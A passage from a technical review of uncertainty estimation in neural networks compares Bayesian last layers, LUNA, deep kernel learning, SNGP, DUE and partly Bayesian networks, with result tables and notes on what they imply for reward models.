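where the sum runs over pairs of heads and ∇f is the gradient of a head's output with respect to the inputs. The squared cosine is 1 when two gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The heads can satisfy this term only if the features allow functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere. After training, LUNA discards the heads and fits an ordinary Bayesian last layer to the features. To choose settings, Thakur and colleagues keep the models in the top 10% by validation score and pick the one whose heads differ most.

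Thakur and colleagues also replaced the log-likelihood with a more direct measure, the percentage by which epistemic uncertainty is higher inside the gap than outside it. The table shows means and standard deviations. An ensemble here is a set of separately trained networks, and a Gaussian process is a distribution directly over functions. They treat the Gaussian process as a reference standard.

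| Dataset and input with the gap | Ordinary Bayesian last layer | LUNA | Ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number | +24 ± 17% | +59 ± 37% | +27 ± 12% | +72 ± 20% |
| Concrete, cement | −6 ± 4% | +56 ± 29% | +121 ± 27% | +76 ± 15% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | +5 ± 6% | +416 ± 198% | +163 ± 27% | +119 ± 20% |
| Boston housing, rooms | −7 ± 4% | −11 ± 5% | −6 ± 11% | −16 ± 7% |
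| Boston housing, "lower status" share | −6 ± 8% | +29 ± 18% | +19 ± 11% | −2 ± 9% |
| Boston housing, pupil–teacher ratio | −4 ± 6% | +61 ± 45% | +40 ± 16% | +18 ± 13% |

The ordinary last layer was clearly less certain in the gap on only one of the six datasets. LUNA was clearly less certain there on five, as was the ensemble, which used no special objective. LUNA's largest gain in uncertainty was in the superplasticizer gap, but its typical error there was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary last layer. Their log-likelihoods were almost identical (−4.28 and −4.29) despite the very different uncertainties.

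No method, including the Gaussian process, was less certain in the gap for the number of rooms. This may be a flaw in the test, because the Boston data have 13 inputs and a house whose room count falls in the gap can resemble many training houses in the other twelve.

Varied features help a model learn from new data as well as express uncertainty. Thakur and colleagues also froze the features and refitted only the last layer to new data from the gap, where the true function had unexpected wiggles. The LUNA features could represent the wiggles, while ordinary features represented them poorly, even when the network had more features.

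Estimating uncertainty outside the range of the data is an easier test. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, measured how uncertainty changes with distance from the origin. In one dimension, every method closely matched a Gaussian process except dropout, which switches off random units to produce varied predictions.

### Fitting the features by marginal likelihood

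Ordinary training chooses features that suit a single setting of w. The marginal likelihood averages over w, so it seems a natural way to obtain features that suit a Bayesian last layer. Write Φ for the matrix whose rows are the training feature vectors, y for the vector of targets, and C = σ²I + ΦΦᵀ/λ. Up to a constant,

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C

The first term measures fit to the data and the second penalises complexity.

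This expression is awkward to optimise because each step needs a matrix inverse. Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, rewrite it with the last layer's mean weights as free variables, which allows ordinary gradient training, and prove that the optimum stays the same.

They argue that the log-determinant improves uncertainty by pressing the training features into a lower-dimensional subspace. In their example, a network with two features and three training points places those points on a straight line in feature space. Inputs between the points leave the line, and their variance rises. A theorem makes this precise for a model with a constant term. The variance of a prediction, divided by σ², equals the minimum of

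‖ν‖² + α‖e‖², subject to φ(x) = Σνᵢφ(xᵢ) + e and Σνᵢ = 1

where α is the prior variance of the weights divided by the noise variance. In words, we rebuild the new feature vector from the training vectors, using weights ν, and pay a price α for any remainder e.

The training inputs leave no remainder, so they provide little information about α. Fiedler and Lucia therefore raise α after training until the score on separate validation data is highest. On a function with one input and two outputs, this raised the test score from −18.14 to −1.83 with features fitted by marginal likelihood, and from −19.20 to −1.95 with features from ordinary training. Retuning α improved the score by more than 16 points in both cases, while fitting the features by marginal likelihood improved it by about 1 point before retuning and 0.12 after.

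Retuning requires labelled validation points whose features lie outside the training subspace, because α has little effect at other points. It is also unreliable for ignored directions, which may leave no remainder for α to act on.

### When the marginal likelihood overfits

The pressure towards a low-dimensional subspace can also do harm. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) studied networks whose features feed a Gaussian process. A Bayesian last layer is the special case with a linear kernel. On 200 points with one input, fitting the features by marginal likelihood gave a jagged function that extrapolated wildly. In the fitted model, the function's values at all inputs were almost perfectly correlated. The same network overfitted less when trained in the ordinary way.

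Their explanation starts by writing C as sM, where s is an overall scale that training can adjust. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀM⁻¹y/N for N data points, and the fit term then equals −N/2 whatever the features are. They conclude that training mainly improves the complexity term, which it can do by correlating every point with every other.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best s depends on both the targets and the features, so the fit to the data has only moved into another term. They add that the original argument would also apply to simple kernels, and would predict nearly straight fits that practitioners do not see.

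Suppose there are two data points, and M has ones on its diagonal and a correlation ρ off it. With the best s, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) if the two targets are equal and ½ ln((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) if they are opposite. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 increases the log marginal likelihood by 1.47 in the first case and decreases it by 1.47 in the second. The data therefore constrain the correlations, as the response argues, but a flexible feature map can satisfy the constraint by giving equal targets a correlation near 1 and opposite targets a correlation near −1. With a linear last layer, this puts all the feature vectors on one line, in proportion to their targets. If the pattern held at every input, each feature would be a scaled copy of the prediction, and the standard deviation would be the same percentage of the predicted value inside the gap and outside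 it.

The response does not dispute the experimental results. Wilson and co-authors accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit, and recommend care with initialisation, pretraining and the choice of objective. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) had also accepted that such a model can overfit even when its complexity term makes it appear simple, and *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) restates the finding.

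Ober and colleagues trained a large network to predict age from photographs of faces, using a variational version of the marginal likelihood. When they doubled the batch size from 100 to 200, the training objective improved from 1.03 to 1.43 per data point, but the test score fell from −4.7 to −10.4. They infer that the noise from small random batches had been preventing overfitting.

A distribution over the feature weights worked better. On the one-dimensional problem, sampling the network weights removed the overfitting and produced wide uncertainty away from the data. On the face photographs, a less computationally demanding sampling method raised the test score from −4.7 to 0.42. The same sampling without a Bayesian output layer reached 0.39, so most of the gain came from sampling the feature weights. Sampling also cut the typical error from 0.38 to 0.16, so better predictions account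 for part of the improvement.

### Variational training and penalties on derivatives

The variational Bayesian last layer of Harrison and colleagues is designed for small batches. It learns a Gaussian over w with mean m and covariance S, and maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Per data point, the bound is the average of

log N(yᵢ; mᵀφᵢ, σ²) − φᵢᵀSφᵢ/(2σ²)

minus 1/N times the divergence between the learned Gaussian and the prior. The second term penalises variance at the training points. Nothing in the bound concerns inputs without data, and when the learned Gaussian equals the exact posterior, the bound equals the marginal likelihood. Any difference in the features must therefore come from how training proceeds, including batch noise and the fixed prior that Harrison and colleagues use.

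On ordinary UCI splits, their method had a higher log-likelihood than a last layer trained on the exact marginal likelihood on three of six datasets, by 0.35 on Boston, 0.38 on Yacht and 0.04 on Power. It was lower by 0.13 on Concrete and 0.68 on Energy, and equal on Wine. They also plot a fit to a cubic function with a gap in the training data. Uncertainty rises in the gap, as it should, but that model also has a distribution over its feature weights, so the plot is not evidence about point-estimated features.

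Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, change the objective directly. The slope of the predicted function is linear in w, so a Gaussian over w implies a Gaussian over slopes. They maximise

log marginal likelihood − KL(π ‖ posterior over slopes)

where KL is a measure of how far one distribution is from another and π is a broad Gaussian centred on zero. The training data contain no slopes, so the model can remain uncertain about them and still fit the data. The penalty is lopsided. If π has variance 1 and the posterior over a slope is centred on zero, a posterior variance of 0.01 costs about 47, and a variance of 100 costs only 1.8. Watson and colleagues evaluate the penalty at training inputs with random noise added, which encourages features that change in varied ways near the data.

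Four regression tests measure uncertainty in gaps in the training data. They use real data from a pole balanced on a cart, atmospheric carbon dioxide, and two robot arms called Sarcos and WAM. The results are log-likelihoods for networks with leaky ReLU units and for a Gaussian process.

| Test | Ordinary network | Last layer, marginal likelihood | With slope penalty | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
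| Cart and pole | −5,801 | −116 | −11.7 | −4.0 |
| Carbon dioxide | −15.7 | −11.2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Sarcos | −199 | −380 | −52 | −5.1 |
| WAM | −39.5 | −379 | −35 | −2.1 |

The slope penalty improved the last layer on all four tests, but on three of them it still did much worse than the Gaussian process. On both robot arms, a last layer trained by marginal likelihood scored worse than an ordinary network with no Bayesian layer, which is consistent with the overfitting that Ober and colleagues report. Part of the improvement again came from more accurate predictions. On Sarcos, the typical error fell from 3.69 to 2.80. Watson and colleagues found that when the model chose its own training points on the cart-and-pole data, its final error with the slope penalty matched that of a Gaussian process.

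### From small tables to reward models

The cause that Thakur and colleagues identify applies to models trained on comparisons as well as to those trained on numbers. If developers choose a reward model by its accuracy or likelihood on held-out comparisons from the same source, they can miss overconfidence elsewhere, just as validation scores did not reveal it for the cubic function.

The size of the effect may not carry over to reward models. The UCI networks learned their features from scratch, on tables with at most a few dozen inputs. A reward model usually takes its features from a language model trained on vast amounts of text, and those features may vary across answers that no annotator has compared. If a developer freezes them, the weight penalties and overfitting described here cannot flatten them. Experiments on small tables cannot show whether this variation is relevant to reward.

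The most extreme scores may not carry over to reward models either. They arise when a regression model estimates its noise as almost zero, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood has no noise variance to estimate. But underestimating uncertainty modestly could do more harm in a reward model than on a tabular dataset, because training pushes a policy toward inputs that the reward model scores too highly, whereas the inputs in a gap test are chosen without regard to the model's errors.

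Text also has no natural axis along which to cut a gap, and the Boston housing result shows that a gap along one of 13 inputs may already be too weak. For a closer test of reward models, developers could withhold all comparisons of one recognisable kind, such as those where the shorter answer is correct. They could then compare the standard deviation of reward differences on the withheld pairs with that on familiar pairs, as Thakur and colleagues did for their gaps.

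## Experiments on feature collapse in image classifiers

Images allow a more natural test than leaving a gap in tabular training data. Researchers train a classifier on one collection of images, show it images from another, and check whether its uncertainty rises. If the feature map gives images from both collections the same features, no last layer can tell them apart.

### Why classifiers discard information

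Suppose a network has to separate photographs of cats from photographs of lorries. Training rewards a high probability for the correct label, and only differences between cats and lorries can raise that probability. Background colour does not help, and a penalty on the network's weights discourages features that encode it. The features might measure little more than whether a photograph shows fur or flat metal. A photograph of a rug would then have features similar to those of a cat photograph, and a Bayesian last layer would give its predictions for both the same confidence.

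The same loss of information can help a classifier generalise. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) trained networks on plain handwritten digits and tested them on coloured copies. Features that ignore colour make the coloured digits easy to classify but hard to detect as unusual. Constraining the features to keep colour lowered accuracy on the coloured digits.

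### A collapse small enough to plot

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, by Joost van Amersfoort and co-workers, shows feature collapse in a two-dimensional example. The training points form two clusters in a plane, one for each class. A grid of unrelated points surrounds them, and one of these points is marked with a star. A network trained to separate the clusters maps the whole plane onto a single line in feature space, which puts the starred point on top of one class's training points. A second network, trained with a constraint on distances in feature space, keeps the starred point away from both classes.

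In a similar test with two crescent-shaped classes, an ordinary classifier was uncertain only along the boundary between them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also put a Gaussian process on the features of an unconstrained network. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the training data in feature space, but the model was still confident far from the crescents. Uncertainty rose away from the data only when the network was constrained.

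They also prove that the marginal likelihood of such a model can grow without limit if the feature map is free to push training points together. The proof extends Ober and colleagues' argument about overfitting, and both concern training points. The evidence that unfamiliar points also collapse comes from the plots.

### Bounding distances from both sides

The constraint requires that, for every pair of inputs,

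L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz.

Residual connections make the lower bound possible. A residual block adds its input to the result of its own calculation, so it computes h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α below 1. Then g can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs, and

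(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

Over B blocks the factors multiply, which gives L₁ = (1 − α)ᴮ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᴮ.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small. A weight matrix W stretches any vector by at most a factor of W's largest singular value, called its spectral norm. At each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen cap c, scales W down to bring the norm to c. Common activation functions such as the ReLU never stretch distances, so if g has a single layer, α is at most c.

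The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For 12 blocks and α = 0.5, the feature distance can range from 1/4,096 to 130 times the input distance. In practice, researchers relax the constraint much further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest cap that did not hurt accuracy on photographs, which was about 3. With a cap above 1, g can cancel its input entirely, so the formula no longer gives a positive lower bound.

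Other parts of the network also break the guarantee. Batch normalisation, which rescales features during training, can stretch distances too. In trained networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found stretch factors of up to about 12, with 95% of them above 1, so they capped these layers as well. Image networks also shrink the picture as they process it, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that earlier methods for building bi-Lipschitz residual networks do not account for this. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values and the feature vector in these experiments has 640, so any continuous feature map must give some different images the same features. Experiments on photographs therefore test whether a loose form of the constraint helps, without a guarantee that it prevents collapse.

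### Photographs against house numbers

The standard test measures whether a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) is more uncertain about images from SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) than about CIFAR-10 images. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

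Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two existing models that combine a network with a Gaussian process, SV-DKL and GPDNN, training each with and without the constraint. Their own proposal, DUE, is the constrained GPDNN with a simpler training procedure.

| Model | Feature network | Spectral normalisation | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | No | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | No | 93.7% | 0.876 |
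| Ordinary classifier | Wide ResNet | No | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN (DUE) | Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Five ordinary classifiers combined | Wide ResNet | No | 96.6% | 0.967 |

SV-DKL rises from chance to 0.959 with the constraint, but the network changed too. The unconstrained models use VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained ones use a Wide ResNet, which has them. An ordinary Wide ResNet classifier with no Gaussian process and no spectral normalisation scores 0.932, well above either VGG-19 model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the change of network.

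The scores also measure collapse only indirectly. The two unconstrained models have the same network design but score 0.498 and 0.876. We can't tell from the AUROC whether training produced very different features or the output layers used the features very differently.

### SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. For their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), they kept the network fixed and switched only spectral normalisation on and off.

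SNGP is a Bayesian last layer with one extra step. After computing φ(x), it passes the result through a layer of D = 1,024 cosines,

ψ(x) = √(2/D) cos(Wφ(x) + b)

where training never changes the random numbers in W and b. A linear layer with a Gaussian prior follows, and the Laplace approximation gives its posterior. For two classes the precision matrix is I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ψᵢψᵢᵀ, which is the H of the earlier sections with λ = 1 and ψ in place of the feature differences.

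The cosines make the variance return to its prior value when an input's features are far from all the training features. This is because the product ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′) is close to exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. But if φ(x) = φ(x′), then ψ(x) = ψ(x′), so the cosines cannot undo a collapse. SNGP relies on spectral normalisation to prevent one.

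SNGP's finite number of cosines causes another problem. In a regression test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP trained on 1,000 points was very uncertain in a gap between two groups of training points. With a million points from the same distribution, its uncertainty in the gap was as low as on the data. This is the falling ceiling on variance described earlier. DUE's Gaussian process, which does not rely on a fixed set of features, stayed uncertain in the gap.

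*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) repeated the image tests of SNGP with the same type of Wide ResNet. The table compares the cosine layer alone with full SNGP. The 2020 scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a different measure for which higher is also better, so scores can be compared only within each year.

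| Training images, unfamiliar images | 2020, cosine layer only | 2020, SNGP | 2022, cosine layer only | 2022, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.798 |

Spectral normalisation helped on all four tests in 2020, but in 2022 its effect was within the reported margins of error on every one. The cosine layer still helped in 2022. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it alone raised an ordinary classifier's score from 0.946 to 0.964. The two papers differ in how they score uncertainty and how they accumulate the precision matrix, and either difference may have contributed to the change in results.

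The result for text was more favourable. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to sort users' requests to a chatbot into 150 categories, then tested how well it detected requests that fitted none of them. The cosine layer alone had an AUROC of 0.941, and adding spectral normalisation raised it to 0.969, slightly above an ensemble of ten networks (0.964). Of these tests, this one is the most similar to reward modelling, although a request on a new topic is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in an answer on a familiar topic.

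### Neural collapse

Feature collapse concerns unfamiliar inputs, while a related pattern called neural collapse concerns the training inputs. If training continues after a classifier labels almost every training image correctly, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out until they are equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho named the pattern in 2020.

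DUE's results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with tight clusters of this kind. Its Gaussian process summarises the training data by a small set of representative points in feature space. Accuracy was 95.56% with ten such points, as many as there are classes, and 95.49% with 1,000.

When features collapse fully, ten classes give ten distinct feature vectors, which span at most ten of the 640 dimensions. The training data therefore add precision to an ordinary Bayesian last layer only in those dimensions, and the variance in the rest stays at its prior value. This makes an unfamiliar image easy to detect if its features fall outside those dimensions, so neural collapse can help. But an unfamiliar image whose features match one of the ten vectors gets the same variance as the training images with that vector.

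Near-certain predictions also reduce how much the data add to the posterior precision. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the fitted probability p of the correct label is 99% for each image, the factors p(1 − p) for one class add up to about 50. At 99.99% they add up to 0.5, less than a prior precision of 1. The variance on familiar images then stays close to its prior value, so it differs less from the variance on unfamiliar images.

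Neural collapse also erases differences within a class, such as those between puppies and adult dogs. A reward model has no classes, but by analogy, answers with equal predicted rewards would have nearly equal feature vectors.

### Predicting mistakes on damaged images

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Postels, Segu and colleagues, evaluates methods that, like a Bayesian last layer, use a single fixed setting of the feature weights. It tests whether uncertainty is higher on the images that a model gets wrong. This requires more than recognising a house number as unfamiliar, which can be done without knowing anything about the classifier's mistakes.

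This test used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and images damaged in 15 ways, such as by noise and blur, at five levels of severity. It also included networks that label every pixel of a street scene. One set of scenes consisted of real photographs with similar damage, and the other came from a driving simulator in which the sun sets and rain grows heavier. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

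| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), uses spectral normalisation and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats an input as uncertain if its features are improbable under these Gaussians. MIR is similar but counters collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input instead. In the driving simulator, DDU was slightly worse than guessing.

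Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only fixed-feature method that consistently beats an ordinary classifier. Their figures support this on three of the four tests. On the fourth, run in the simulator, SNGP scores 0.853, marginally below the ordinary classifier's 0.854. Ensembles beat SNGP on all four tests, and dropout beats it on three.

Detecting unfamiliar images and predicting mistakes were largely separate abilities. DCU, a method that trains its features to distinguish individual images, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.992. It scored 0.794 at predicting its own mistakes on damaged CIFAR-10 images, which was barely above the ordinary classifier's score.

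Postels and colleagues also tested each constraint at different strengths on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. A stronger constraint should give better uncertainty estimates, but they found a clear benefit only for MIR, where the correlation between strength and uncertainty quality was 0.76. For DUQ, which penalises gradients that are too large or too small, the correlation was −0.83. The two methods with spectral normalisation had correlations of opposite sign, 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU.

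Two design choices weaken this as a test of the distance bound. The network for the digits was a multilayer perceptron, which normally has no residual connections, and without them spectral normalisation provides no lower bound. Postels and colleagues also chose each method's settings by validation loss. This selected a gradient penalty of zero for DUQ and caps of 6 or 7 for SNGP and DDU, far above the 1 that the theory requires. Selecting by validation score does not favour a constraint whose benefit appears away from the training data, as Thakur and colleagues found in regression.

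Postels and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. First, DDU, MIR and DCU measure where an input lies in feature space without using the prediction, whereas SNGP derives its uncertainty from the prediction. Second, all these methods fix the feature weights and so omit the second term of the variance decomposition. Ensembles and dropout both vary the features and score better, which fits the second explanation. However, fixed weights cannot explain the gap between SNGP and DDU, since both have them.

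Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish distance from the training data, which helps to guard against unfamiliar inputs, from distance from the boundary between classes, which identifies ambiguous ones. SNGP's predicted probability reflects both, and they recommend choosing a measure according to the risk. They also recommend combining SNGP with an ensemble, because a single SNGP model does not represent uncertainty about its features. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.099 for one SNGP model, 0.092 for an ensemble of ordinary networks and 0.042 for an ensemble of SNGP models. Almost all of the improvement over the ordinary ensemble came from the cosine layer, since an ensemble with that layer but no spectral normalisation reached 0.041.

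### Which distances matter

Postels and colleagues also suspect that the constraint preserves the wrong distance. Spectral normalisation bounds changes in features relative to the Euclidean distance between inputs, which treats every pixel alike. In a 32 by 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, adding faint noise that changes all 3,072 values by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 2.8. Turning a two by two patch of pixels from black to white, which could close a gap in a digit, moves it 3.5. A feature map that preserved distances exactly would therefore have to move the features almost as far for the noise as for the patch.

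In 2020 Liu and colleagues argued that the bounds usually preserve meaningful differences, because the upper bound suppresses meaningless noise and the lower bound protects real changes. That holds if the distance in the formula is already meaningful. By 2022 they described the relation between surface distance and meaning as complex and varying across the input space, and they called preserving distances exactly impossible and probably undesirable. They noted that SNGP still improved results on images and text.

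The mismatch could be worse for a reward model. Changing one digit in a long calculation can make the answer wrong while leaving nearly all of the text unchanged. A paraphrase can change most of the words without changing the meaning. If the distance between inputs reflects how much of the text differs, the upper bound keeps the features of the right and wrong answers close together. The last layer would then need many more comparisons to learn the difference.

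Data augmentation gives developers more control over which differences the features keep. Developers alter training images without changing their labels, and the network learns to ignore those alterations. Liu and colleagues added AugMix, a standard set of image alterations, to the model with only the cosine layer. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose from 0.964 to 0.978. With both AugMix and spectral normalisation, the AUROC was 0.976. For text, they say a model should be sensitive to changes such as inserting the word "not".

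### Pretrained features

Charpentier and colleagues tested the parts of these methods separately, using DUE and NatPN, which estimates how densely the training data cover each region of feature space. Residual connections contributed most to reducing collapse. The full distance constraint improved detection of unfamiliar images on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of medical images. It also reduced accuracy on altered versions of the training images.

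Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. In small examples, some features that did not help separate the classes still disappeared completely. Brown and colleagues included reconstruction among the extra tasks for their Atari reward model. This result suggests reconstruction may not preserve a detail that matters to the reward.

Pretraining had a larger effect. Charpentier and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from different starting points and averaged detection scores over five unfamiliar datasets. DUE scored 80.0% from random weights, 81.7% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, and 90.2% after pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset. Its accuracy also rose, from 72.4% to 82.4%. NatPN scored 85.8%, 76.9% and 89.1%, so pretraining on the narrower CIFAR-100 made its detection worse.

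The ImageNet result may overstate how much pretraining helps with entirely new inputs. One of the five unfamiliar datasets, STL-10, consists of images from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to distinguish them before training on CIFAR-100.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that continuing to train a pretrained network alongside the uncertainty layer generally worked better than freezing it. The frozen networks had learned their features by classifying CIFAR-100, so they may already have discarded whatever did not separate its classes. Training a whole language model on comparisons creates a similar incentive to discard anything that does not help predict the annotators' choices.

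## Last-layer posteriors compared with partly and fully Bayesian networks

In the image tests, ensembles and dropout, which vary the features, generally predicted a classifier's mistakes better than methods that keep the features fixed. A developer who wants some of that benefit has to decide whether to treat the last layer, some other group of weights, or all the weights as uncertain.

The exact whole-network posterior would be the natural standard for judging these choices, but researchers have struggled to compute it even for small image classifiers. Izmailov and co-workers used 512 specialised AI chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that would converge on the exact posterior given enough time. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined samples from three of these runs. If each run had explored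 the whole posterior, all three would make nearly the same predictions. Their predictions agreed on 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of damaged image. Resampling within a single run left agreement above 94%, so small samples don't explain the difference. Experiments therefore compare one approximation with another, and a fully Bayesian network's poor score may result from its approximation.

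### How few random weights are enough

Sharma and colleagues prove that a network needs very little randomness to represent complicated predictions. Their proof starts from the known result that, for any distribution of an outcome y given an input x, some function f reproduces the distribution through y = f(η, x), where η is noise drawn independently of x. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous f. A network with fixed weights and a few noise variables can therefore approximate the distribution of y as closely as desired, provided that a continuous f exists, the noise enters before the last layer, and other units carry x past that point intact. The constructions use at least as many noise variables as outputs, so one random bias is enough for a single number such as a reward.

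A network that is random only in its last layer does not meet these conditions. Its output is linear in w, so a Gaussian over w always gives a Gaussian over the output, with no skew and only one peak. In the earlier example with correctness and length, two equally plausible feature maps predicted reward differences of +3.36 and −3.36. A single Gaussian cannot put half its probability near each value and little in between.

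Making every weight random does not meet the theorem's conditions either. If each weight's variance has a lower limit above zero, noise in every unit can blur the input x before later layers use it. In a small regression test, a network whose weights all had a standard deviation of at least 0.25 could not match the average of the data, while a network with one random bias could.

Classification is an exception to the limit on last layers, because the network only has to output the right probability for each label, which even a network with no random weights can do. Predicting votes between two answers is a classification problem, so an ordinary reward model is already universal in this sense. But it still cannot distinguish divided annotators from a lack of data. The theorem covers which distributions of outcomes a network can represent, not whether training on limited data will give it the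 right epistemic uncertainty.

### Results from four approximations

Sharma and colleagues then compared partly and fully random networks under four methods of inference. On a regression problem with one input, they used HMC to sample either the first layer's weights or all the weights. Both versions were properly uncertain in a gap in the training data, and the partial version took about a seventh of the time. However, they multiplied the prior variance in the partial version by the total number of weights divided by the number of random ones. By the same rule, if only the last layer were random, its 51 weights out of 2,701 would get a prior variance 53 times as large as in the fully random network.

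They also ran HMC on UCI tables, gradually making more of the weights random, starting with those that were largest after ordinary training. Performance at first improved on both ordinary and gap splits, then levelled off on the ordinary splits and got worse on the gap splits.

Mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by an independent Gaussian for each weight, gave a more striking result in favour of the last layer. In another one-input test, a network with random weights only in its last layer was far more uncertain in the gap than one with random weights throughout. The fully random network could express that uncertainty, so its lower uncertainty was probably caused by the crude approximation, which is known to behave badly when it covers many layers.

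With a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with only its input and output layers random slightly outperformed a fully random one, even though it had about 900 times fewer random weights. The fourth method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. It worked better when applied only to the input layer and first block of layers than to the whole network. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better) for variational inference on a larger image network.

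| Random part of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |
| All layers | 0.214 | 0.944 |

A random output layer was no better than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on CIFAR-100. Extending the randomness one block further down gave the best score on both. These experiments support partly Bayesian networks, but not the last layer in particular. The best group of weights to make random also changed with the inference method.

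### Linearising the whole network

Linearisation is a cheaper way to include every weight. Let u be a small change in the last layer's weights and v a small change in all the earlier weights. Near the trained network, the reward is approximately

r(x) ≈ r̂(x) + uᵀφ(x) + vᵀg(x)

where r̂(x) is the trained network's prediction and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the earlier weights. The expression is linear in u and v, so the last-layer formulas still apply, with the pair (φ, g) in place of φ. Removing g gives back the last-layer posterior.

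Wilson and colleagues compare the two versions by their marginal likelihoods. Their theorem concerns a network with random, untrained weights, as the number of data points n and the width d of each layer grow towards infinity in a fixed ratio. They use random-matrix theory, which describes how the eigenvalues of very large random matrices are distributed, to calculate the limit of the negative log marginal likelihood per data point. For Gaussian inputs, this limit is at least (1 + ln 2π)/2, or about 1.42.

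A Bayesian last layer and a fully Bayesian network can both approach this limit if the network's width far exceeds the number of data points and the prior is suitable. When data points far outnumber the features, only the fully Bayesian network can approach it, and the last layer's value grows without bound as the assumed noise shrinks to zero. This makes sense because the theorem's targets are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. A last layer with d weights can fit at most d arbitrary numbers exactly, while each earlier layer has about d² weights.

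The regime that favours the whole network is common in practice. Wilson and colleagues note that a standard ImageNet classifier has 2,048 final features and 1.28 million training images. They argue, however, that training removes the last layer's disadvantage. After they trained small networks, the last layer had a better marginal likelihood than the whole network on synthetic data, images and UCI tables.

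This is weaker evidence than it appears. Let K be the matrix of prior covariances between training outputs, multiplied by λ, and let τ be the noise variance. Once the trained network fits the data, the misfit term disappears and the negative log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

½ log det(K + λτI)

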